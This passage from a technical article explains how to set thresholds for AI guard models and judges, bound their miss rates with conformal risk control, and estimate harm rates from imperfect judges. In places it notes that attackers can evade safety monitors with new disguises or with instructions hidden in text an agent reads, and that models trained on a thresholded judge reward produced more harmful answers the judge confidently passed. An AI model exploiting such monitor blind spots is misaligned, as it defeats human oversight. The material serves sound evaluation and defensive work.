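Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. Only the relative sizes matter, so nobody has to price a harmful answer in dollars. But Elkan warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. If a team counts a user's lost goodwill as the cost of a false alarm, and also counts keeping that goodwill as a benefit of showing a harmless answer, it counts the same loss twice. In the example above, this would raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.18.

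### What goes wrong with uncalibrated scores

The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability. With the temperature of 6.2 that Hu fitted for Gemma-2-9B, a raw score of 0.1 corresponds to a harm probability of about 0.41. A team that applied its threshold of 0.1 to the raw scores would be treating a miss as only 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, when it meant nine times.

If a classifier ranks items well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan suggests trying many thresholds on labelled items and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. The labelled items need the same base rate as the traffic.

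Hu shows how much the base rate and the costs of errors can change the choice of moderator. The table applies Hu's cost formula and measured error rates to 1,000 items, of which 50 are harmful. A false alarm is assigned a cost of 1. The last row is added for comparison.

| Moderator | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 120 | 364 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 181 | 220 |
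| Gemma-2-9B | 262 | 296 |
| Flag nothing | 50 | 500 |

Hu concludes that OLMo, which misses more than half of harmful items, is the best choice when harm is this rare. But if a missed harmful item and a false alarm count as equally bad, flagging nothing would do even better. Hu compares the models at their default thresholds, which produce far too many false alarms for such traffic. With scores calibrated to this traffic and a threshold of 0.5, a moderator would flag only items that are more likely harmful than not, and would do at least as well as flagging nothing.

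### A threshold for each kind of harm

Elkan uses credit card fraud as an example of costs that vary from case to case. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing an honest one loses it $20, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 4%, so it should refuse some payments that are probably honest.

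The same reasoning gives each kind of harmful content its own threshold. In this table the costs are invented, and a false alarm again costs 1:

| Kind of harm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 1 | 0.5 |
| Instructions for stalking someone | 19 | 0.05 |
| Working recipe for a nerve agent | 9,999 | 0.0001 |

Setting a lower threshold for more serious harms can block an answer with a 6% chance of helping a stalker while allowing one with a 30% chance of being a mild insult. This requires a separate probability for each kind of harm, just as levels of severity do. FlexGuard's strictness thresholds apply to a severity score instead.

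False alarms also vary in severity. Refusing to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug is worse than refusing to write a crude joke. Very low thresholds are hard to verify. Among 10,000 answers that each have a 0.0001 probability of harm, the expected number of harmful answers is one, so a few hundred labelled items provide almost no evidence about whether the score is right.

### Choosing without stating costs

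Many teams set a limit on false alarms rather than put numbers on harm. For example, to block at most 5% of harmless prompts, they score a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only the highest-scoring 5% reach it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model built around an explicit limit on false alarms and a limit on delay.

A limit on false alarms is easy to explain to a product manager, but it doesn't show how much harm gets through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of violations. It caught 85% of the violations in a hand-picked set while blocking 9% of acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, it caught 54% while blocking 10% of acceptable actions. A team that tracked only false alarms would have seen a difference of one percentage point and missed the much larger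 drop in violations caught.

A strict limit on false alarms also requires scores that are well spread out. If a guard model scores nearly every item 0 or 1, there may be no threshold that gives a false-alarm rate close to 1%. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier caught far more harm than a reasoning guard model under a strict limit, because the reasoning model's confidence scores had moved toward 0 and 1.

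Another habit is to pick the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated scores, this threshold is half the best F1 the classifier can reach, so it never exceeds 0.5. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 gets a threshold of 0.4, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If its best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, and a miss counts as nine times as bad. This makes little sense, because how bad a miss is shouldn't depend on how good the classifier is. A classifier that can't tell harmful items from harmless ones gets its best F1 by flagging everything.

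The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the other items in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if that is the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other item scores 0.5, the threshold rises to a third, so the item counts as negative.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two further rules. One maximizes the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). For calibrated scores, this is the same as setting the threshold at the base rate, so if 1% of traffic is harmful, the rule implicitly weights a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that none of them gets through. The next harmful item may still score lower and get through, which is the problem conformal risk control addresses.

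### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from labelled examples so that the expected rate of some error on future items stays within a stated budget. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it. Suppose a developer wants a guard model to miss at most 5% of harmful answers:

1. Collect *n* harmful answers that the guard model hasn't trained on, say 100, and score them.
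2. Set the budget α, here 0.05.
3. For each possible threshold, work out the observed miss rate, which is the share of the 100 answers with scores below it.
4. Take the highest threshold that satisfies this condition:

n/(n + 1) × observed miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 answers, the condition becomes (misses + 1) / 101 ≤ 0.05, which allows four misses. The developer therefore sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Requiring only an observed miss rate of 5% would have allowed five misses. Adding 1 to the misses counts the next, unseen answer as a miss.

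This works because, if the next harmful answer comes from the same source as the 100 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when they are all ranked by score. The filter misses it only if it is among the five lowest, and the chance of that is at most 5/101, or 4.95%.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, or even be probabilities. With a poor score, the method still meets the budget, but only by flagging most harmless answers too. It also works for errors that come in degrees. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to find tumours in medical images, with a budget of 10% for missed tumour pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%.

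The method requires that lowering the threshold never increase the error. Misses meet this condition because a lower threshold never adds any. The total cost from the earlier sections doesn't, because a lower threshold can add false alarms that outweigh the misses it prevents. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the error can exceed the budget by almost any amount.

The budget for missed harmful answers can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of labelled harmful answers. To promise that a filter will miss at most 0.1% of harmful answers, evaluators need at least 999 labelled ones, and more if the threshold lets the filter miss any of them.

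Some judges return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) changes the judge's instructions instead. It searches for instructions that lead the judge to block few harmless requests, and uses a statistical test to certify that the rate of missed attacks stays within the allowed limit.

### What the guarantee leaves out

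The argument about ranks assumes that future items resemble the calibration items. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new items together would not change the probabilities. Attackers who want to get past the filter can break this assumption by finding a new disguise that lowers the guard model's scores. The next harmful answer is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the filter may miss far more than 5%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) also states that the prediction model has to stay fixed, so a developer who updates the guard model needs to choose the threshold again.

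Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over both the next item and the calibration sample, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many developers each used their own 100 harmful answers in the example above, about 44% of them would get a threshold whose true miss rate is above 5%, and lower miss rates among the others would offset this in the average. A developer with only one sample could therefore have a miss rate above 5% even though the guarantee holds.

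A stricter version reduces the risk from an unlucky sample. To be 95% sure that the true miss rate is at most 5%, the developer could allow only one miss among the 100 answers instead of four. The threshold then drops to the second-lowest score, and false alarms rise. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions and recommends the stricter one when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough labelled examples.

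Their monitor follows an answer or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below the threshold. The main experiments limit false alarms, not misses, and count them per conversation rather than per turn. This matters because a long conversation gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per turn and independent errors, 64% of harmless 20-turn conversations would trigger an alarm.

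Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on two collections of harmful interactions, and false alarms stayed within the limit on both. The share of harmful answers caught depended on the classifier. On one collection, a classifier trained for that dataset caught nearly all of them. On the other, which contained multi-turn attacks by human testers, the monitor used scores from Llama Guard and caught less than 80% even at the loosest false-alarm limits. The simple threshold gave earlier warnings than a more complex statistical monitor.

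### Phones, payments and averages

Mistakes are more serious when an agent operates a phone, because a wrong tap can send money or share private files. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a risk model that scores each action the agent proposes. The phone carries out only the actions that score below a threshold chosen by conformal risk control. A second model examines each remaining action and recommends cancelling it, rethinking it or asking the user.

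With a harm budget of 5%, the method set a threshold of 0.952. On 1,075 held-out actions, this threshold allowed about 90% to go ahead, and 2.42% were both harmful and carried out. A fixed threshold of 0.9 allowed 89%, with a harm rate of 1.86%. The calibrated threshold interrupted slightly fewer actions than the fixed one but used more of the harm budget.

Feng and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on the harmful share of the actions that the agent carries out, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including the blocked ones. On a separate test of 150 harmful tasks, the harmful steps that the agent carried out made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of the steps carried out. The guarantee didn't cover this test because it came from a different source.

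An error rate averaged over all actions can hide a much higher rate where errors do the most harm. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studied the commands that agents send to tools such as email and banking. A command has several fields, and hidden text in a web page may do little harm if it influences the body of an email but a lot if it changes the recipient. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields. If all the errors fell on those fields, a 1% limit on the average error rate across fields would allow a rate of about 8% among them.

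In one experiment, a filter with an overall budget of 10% had an error rate of only 2.9% but let through every attack on a target field. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each kind of field its own threshold and budget. With a 1% budget for target fields, the error rate was at most 0.3% across six models, but the agents kept only 9% to 15% of their usefulness on harmless tasks. Credentials such as passwords had at most 22 calibration examples at a time, too few to certify a 1% budget, so the method grouped them with other rare, high-risk fields.

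### Sending uncertain items to someone else

Filters don't have to decide every case themselves. They can pass low scores, block high ones and send the middle band to a person or a stronger judge. If this reviewer is always right and each review has a cost of C_review, the cheapest choice is:

- **Show** the answer if p × C_miss is less than C_review.
- **Block** it if (1 − p) × C_false alarm is less than C_review.
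- **Send it on** otherwise.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 9 and a review 0.2. The filter should then show answers whose probability of being harmful is below about 0.02, block those above 0.8 and send the rest for review. The review range extends much further above 0.1, the threshold without review, than below it, because wrongly blocking an answer has a much smaller loss than missing a harmful one. If a review has a loss of 0.9 or more, the filter should skip review and use the single threshold of 0.1.

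Hu tested referral by sending on the half of the items each model was least confident about. Among the items left to the model, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo still got 24.7% wrong, down from about 32%. Temperature scaling can't lower these error rates because it keeps the items in the same order of confidence. Few platforms could afford to have people read half of everything, and referring fewer items would leave more errors.

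Referral helps when the judge is uncertain, but its more basic weakness is that the reviewer never sees a harmful answer that the judge confidently rates as safe.

### Confident misses by a well-calibrated judge

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (November 2026) measured this weakness in Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability for a fixed question, in this case whether an answer contains harmful content. They treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%, and sent everything else to a second judge. They chose 93% because it was the lowest cut-off at which confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled items.

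On 1,609 human-labelled answers from WildGuardTest, Jev had an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. It sent on 19.4% of the answers and made no confident false alarms, but it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11.2%).

Misses on a minority of items barely raise the overall ECE, as in Biswas's tests. Jev made 30 errors in about 1,300 confident verdicts, or 2.3%. A calibrated judge with 93% confidence in each verdict would have made about 90.

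Raising the cut-off to 0.99 reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but Jev then sent 63% of all answers for review. Under the cost rule, passing an answer with a 7% chance of harm makes sense if a miss is at most about 14 times as bad as a review. With a cut-off of 0.99, that limit rises to 100 times. Neither cut-off can be justified without an estimate of how much worse a miss is than a review.

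Adding a second judge is of limited help because judges often make the same mistakes. Of Jev's 30 confident misses, Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have shared only about three. In a later check of answers written during training, people labelled ten of Jev's confident passes as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in the study, caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one.

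GPT-4o mini did better on the answers in Jev's uncertain band, catching seven of nine harmful ones, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. To find harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, a developer would have to send human reviewers a random sample of its confident passes as well as the uncertain band.

### Training on the probability or on the verdict

A threshold can do damage in training as well as in filtering. Lee and colleagues used Jev to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made higher-scoring answers more likely. They used two rewards for answers to harmful prompts. One was 1 minus Jev's harm probability, and the other was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

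They then measured how often the model gave a harmful answer that Jev confidently passed, with another guard model, Qwen3Guard, as the reference judge of harmfulness. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama runs that used the same training settings. Each figure is a share of the answers to harmful prompts.

| Reward | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
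| Cut at 0.5 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

This rate fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, including those with other settings and the Qwen model, and it fell significantly in seven. It rose significantly in both runs with the cut-off reward. The usual benchmark wouldn't have shown this increase, since attack success on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16% in both of those runs. With the probability reward and the same settings, attack success fell to 4.0% and 15.3%.

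A likely explanation is that the cut-off reward gives the same score to answers with harm probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, so training doesn't push the model towards the safer one. The model also learns nothing from this reward when all eight answers fall on the same side of the cut-off. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability.

However, the comparison is small and depends heavily on the reference judges. Only two runs used the cut-off reward, both on Llama. A second reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also found increases in both runs. But the increase under Qwen3Guard was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where gpt-oss-120b found no significant change.

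Two annotators checked 200 answers from two of the probability runs and none from the cut-off runs. Some of these were confident misses, which are answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged. The annotators labelled only 13.3% of the confident misses as harmful, so the reference judges overstated this kind of harm by a factor of seven to nine. The annotators often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, and they never both labelled a confident miss as harmful.

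A probability reward doesn't always work either. When WildGuard replaced Jev, confidently passed harm as measured by gpt-oss rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs, though Qwen3Guard's measurements showed no clear change. These results are a good reason to try the probability as a reward before thresholding it at 0.5, but they don't show which reward is safer in general.

### The case for fixed lines

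The cost rule lets a developer adjust every decision, and the people affected can reasonably object to that. A user can read a rule such as "no instructions for hidden surveillance" before asking a question, but nobody can look up in advance whether a question will score 0.09 or 0.11. A developer may also change the threshold without telling anyone.

Another argument for fixed lines is equal treatment. If the threshold depends on estimated consequences, two people who ask for the same thing may get different answers because one seems more likely to misuse it. A rule also gives a blocked user a specific claim to dispute, such as "your post threatens a named person", which a score of 0.83 does not.

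For the gravest harms, some people reject the calculation itself and would say that no number of convenient answers makes up for helping with a massacre. The calculation is also unreliable for those who accept it, because treating a miss as enormously harmful pushes the threshold so low that nobody can check the scores there. The result then depends almost entirely on a guess about how bad a miss would be and an unverified probability, so a plain ban on a list of dangerous procedures is easier to defend.

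A fixed rule still needs someone or something to apply it. Software that enforces "no nerve agent recipes" has to decide whether a garbled chemistry answer is one, and it will sometimes be wrong. If a guard model makes that decision, the rule has a threshold, whether or not the developer chose it deliberately. The guard model may also treat users unequally by scoring the same request differently when someone rewords or translates it. Refusing to trade off grave harms doesn't remove the trade-off, because only a ban on all chemistry would come close to blocking every such recipe.

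A system that uses probabilities can still offer much of what people want from fixed lines. A developer can publish the rule and the threshold, apply both to everyone, and name the broken rule when blocking an answer. The probability measures how sure the system is that the answer breaks the rule. Appeals can start with the cases closest to the threshold.

Fixed rules are most convincing where software can check the condition directly. For example, a phone can require the user to confirm every payment to a new account without estimating whether the payment is harmful. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that hard rules on what untrusted text may influence can give strong guarantees, though without an adjustable budget.

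Feng and colleagues report a harm rate of 24.37% for hand-written rules on phones, compared with 4.37% for their own system. But the same agent had a harm rate of 3.58% with no rules. Rules that only block actions shouldn't make an agent almost seven times as harmful, so the runs probably differed in other ways, and the comparison is weak evidence against fixed rules.

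## How do uncertain labels become a reported rate?

A benchmark usually publishes one number per model, such as the share of the model's answers that are harmful. When a judge gives each answer a harm score, an evaluator can get that number by averaging the scores or by counting the answers that reach a threshold. The two methods can give very different rates for the same answers.

### Averaging scores and counting verdicts

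Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, another 300 a score of 0.3, and the remaining 600 a score of 0.02:

| Answers | Score | Harmful, if the scores are calibrated | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 90 | 0 | 300 |
| 600 | 0.02 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | | 192 | 100 | 400 |

If the scores are calibrated, about 192 of the answers are harmful, a rate of 19.2%. Counting the answers labeled harmful gives 10% at a threshold of 0.5 and 40% at 0.25. Either threshold could be right for a filter, depending on how bad each kind of error is. A developer who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm should use 0.25. But how bad the errors are doesn't affect how many answers are harmful, so a threshold that suits a filter will usually give the wrong rate.

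The average gives the right rate because of what calibration means. Let *Y* be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let *S* be the score. The calibration condition is then:

E[Y | S] = S

Averaging both sides over all answers gives:

E[Y] = E[S]

The left side is the harmful share of the population, and the right side is the population's average score. The average score in a random sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate, meaning that its errors average to zero over many samples.

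Any single estimate can still be inaccurate. If each answer's outcome is independent of the others, the number of harmful answers among these 1,000 will fall between about 174 and 210 in 95% of cases. Three quarters of the variance in this number comes from the 300 answers in the middle group.

However, the scores have to be calibrated on the same answers whose rate the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the developer checked calibration on an older model, where 30% of the middle group was harmful. If only 10% of that group is harmful for the new model, the true count is 90 + 30 + 12 = 132, or 13.2%. The average score would still be 19.2%, and the evaluator couldn't detect the error from the scores alone.

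The argument is partly circular, because confirming that the average score equals the harmful share requires knowing the harmful share. Measuring calibration on other answers does not solve this problem. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that calibration is unlikely to hold for a different distribution of items.

An evaluator can reuse human labels from old answers only if some property stays the same in the new ones. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a framework for estimating how common something is from classifier scores, suggests labelling a second sample, from one of the new datasets, to see which properties were stable. It may then be reasonable to assume that those properties are also stable in other datasets built in a similar way.

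### Correcting the count for the judge's errors

One property that might stay the same is how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it. Let θ be the true harmful share, *p* the share that the judge labels harmful, *q*1 its sensitivity and *q*0 its specificity. The judge's "harmful" verdicts consist of the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

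p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = (q1 + q0 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0), so:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 catches 90 of the 192 harmful answers (46.9%) and passes 798 of the 808 harmless ones (98.8%). A threshold of 0.25 catches 93.8% of the harmful answers and passes 72.8% of the harmless ones. With each threshold's pair of rates, the formula corrects both the 10% reported at 0.5 and the 40% reported at 0.25 to 19.2%.

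When harm is rare, the result depends almost entirely on specificity. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 labels 5% of answers harmful:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

With a specificity of 0.95, false alarms alone would produce a reported rate of 5%. Few evaluators know a judge's specificity well enough to choose between these rows. If people label 100 harmless answers and the judge wrongly flags three, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity is about 0.915 to 0.994. The corrected rate could then be from zero to 4.9%.

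*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related estimator. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate affects the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, where θ is the true rate. If the true rate is 2%, this ratio is 49.

The formula can also return impossible rates. With a specificity of 0.94, the example above would give −1.2%. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the same kind of correction to judges' accuracy, overall and on subsets of a test, and 30 of 35 corrected figures came out above 100%. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so chance was not the main cause. The correction used error rates from the full test, but most of the corrected figures were for subsets that were easier to judge. The same mismatch can also produce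 a wrong rate that looks plausible, which is harder to notice than an impossible one.

### Correcting the average with human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average and corrects it with human labels, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimated rate = mean judge score on all answers + mean of (human label − judge score) on the human-labelled sample

Suppose again that only 10% of the middle group is harmful. A random sample of 200 answers will contain about 60 from that group, of which about 6 are harmful, although the scores imply 18. The scores overcount by 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 19.2% gives the true rate of 13.2%.

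The method works with probabilities, so it needs no threshold, but it also accepts verdicts of 0 and 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that its estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. The expected correction equals the true rate minus the judge's average, so adding it to the judge's average gives the true rate. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

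A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator decide how much weight to give the judge:

estimated rate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the human-labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator picks the λ that minimizes the variance, so a nearly useless judge gets almost no weight. Chen and colleagues also extend the approach to human labels that aren't just 0 or 1, so an evaluator could use soft labels to estimate the average share of raters who would call an answer harmful.

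All of this assumes that people labelled a random sample of the answers under evaluation. If they labelled answers that looked interesting, or reused an old dataset, the average gap between people and the judge in that sample may differ from the gap in the answers under evaluation.

### How wide is the interval?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate. It combines the uncertainty from the judged answers with the uncertainty from the human labels:

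variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q1 + q0 − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of judged answers, and *m*0 and *m*1 are the numbers of answers that people labelled harmless and harmful. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more answers, but the other two shrink only when people label more. Dividing by the square of the Youden index, q1 + q0 − 1, makes the interval very wide when the judge is close to guessing.

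For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each of the two human-labelled groups and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw share of verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

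The example shows how much the methods differ. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers, people label another 200 chosen at random from the same source, and the scores are calibrated, though the evaluator doesn't rely on that. These are the approximate 95% margins of error around 19.2%, in percentage points:

| Method | Using scores | Using verdicts at 0.5 | Using verdicts at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
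| Human labels only | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | does not apply | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| PPI++ | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The scores give the narrowest intervals because they distinguish between answers that get the same verdict. They improve on PPI++ with verdicts by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. More surprisingly, Rogan-Gladen does worse at both thresholds than using the 200 human labels alone.

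Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. For a judge that has equal sensitivity and specificity and can read an unlimited number of answers, human labels alone are always more precise if both values are below about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, both would have to be about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough for the correction to help on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

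Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the human-labelled sample is random. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for a random 10% of each dataset. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

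PPI++ clearly performed best, but the judges hardly helped. They were so weak that the best correction was close to ignoring them. Each dataset had only 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide.

### Where to spend the human labels

Under Rogan-Gladen, an evaluator can choose how many harmless and how many harmful answers people label. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten of each, to get rough error rates. The rest of the budget then follows this approximate rule:

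m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

For the judge that labels 5% of answers harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the rule gives about ten labeled harmless answers for every labeled harmful one. The rule is an approximation that assumes the judge makes few mistakes, so that *p* is close to θ. But more than half of the answers this judge flags are false alarms, and minimizing the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 24 to 1. Either way, most of the labels should go to harmless answers, although evaluators may be tempted to collect harmful ones.

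With prediction-powered methods, evaluators can use the scores to decide where human labels are most useful. An answer at 0.3 is much less certain than one at 0.02, so a human label for it removes more uncertainty. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend making an answer's chance of human review proportional to the standard deviation of its label, √[s(1 − s)] for a calibrated score *s*, with a minimum chance for every answer. The evaluator then weights each human label by the inverse of that chance, so a label for an answer with a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times.

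If people labelled 200 of the 1,000 answers in the example this way, about 24 would come from the top group, 109 from the middle and 67 from the bottom. The margin of error would fall from 4.3 to about 3.9 points. The improvement was also small in simulations by Ameur and colleagues, where the ideal allocation reduced the variance by about 7% compared with choosing answers uniformly. The weighting is essential because the extra labels from the middle group would otherwise bias the estimate.

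Shen and colleagues' method needs fewer human labels because it restricts the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges that are plausible given those labels. It estimates both rates together with the harmful share. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces variance. They tested the method by estimating the share of unsafe answers from a small chatbot on SafeRLHF, a collection of safety data, with a Llama model as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the leading alternatives. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce.

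### When the human labels come from elsewhere

The Rogan-Gladen correction is useful because it can stay accurate when the base rate changes. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 7.35% of them all. The evaluator also has an old human-labelled set in which half the answers are harmful, as in many test sets. The judge flags 46.5% of that set, which is 3.5 percentage points below the human-labelled rate.

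Prediction-powered inference would add those 3.5 points and give 10.9%, more than twice the true rate. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.0735 − 0.03) / 0.87, which is exactly 5%. Lee and colleagues find the same contrast in simulations and conclude that Rogan-Gladen is more robust.

This holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. They may well differ, because answers vary in length, style and difficulty. Suppose the judge's specificity was 0.99 on the old answers but is 0.97 on the new ones, perhaps because the new model writes long refusals that repeat the harmful request. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 7.1% when the true rate is 5%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers.

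Ameur and colleagues derive the size of the error:

bias = [θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old Youden index)

They cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges' sensitivity ranged from 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the agents' records and from 18% to 48% on the longest third. Length may not have caused the drop, since longer records probably also involve harder tasks. Still, a single sensitivity figure would be badly wrong for an agent that tends to produce long records.

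In their own partly simulated test of four agents, Rogan-Gladen with a single pair of error rates had a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Human labels for random samples of each agent's records kept the bias below 0.3 points for every agent, although single estimates were still off by about 2 points on average. They designed this comparison to show judge errors that vary between agents, so it doesn't measure how large the problem is in safety evaluations. But it does support using PPI++ when people can label a random sample of the new answers, because PPI++ doesn't depend on the judge behaving as it did before. Rogan-Gladen is for cases where only old labels exist and there is good reason to think that the error rates carry over.

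### One human-labelled sample for several models

Evaluators often compare models, and it is tempting to measure the judge's errors on one model's answers and reuse them for the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. If Rogan-Gladen uses the same error rates for two models A and B, the specificity in the numerator cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

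estimated difference = (p of B − p of A) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

Any difference in the judge's error rates on the two models then appears as a difference between the models, and dividing by the Youden index enlarges it. Suppose 5% of both models' answers are harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.99 for B. The judge flags 7.35% of A's answers and 5.45% of B's. If A's error rates are used to correct both figures, B's corrected rate is 2.2 points lower than A's, even though their true rates are equal.

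Fiedler's main example uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Its Youden index was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was in fact more accurate by 4.8 percentage points:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
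|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a worse result than no correction, and its interval excluded the true lead. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty but produced an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right with the same total number of human labels as the shared correction, but its interval also excluded the true lead.

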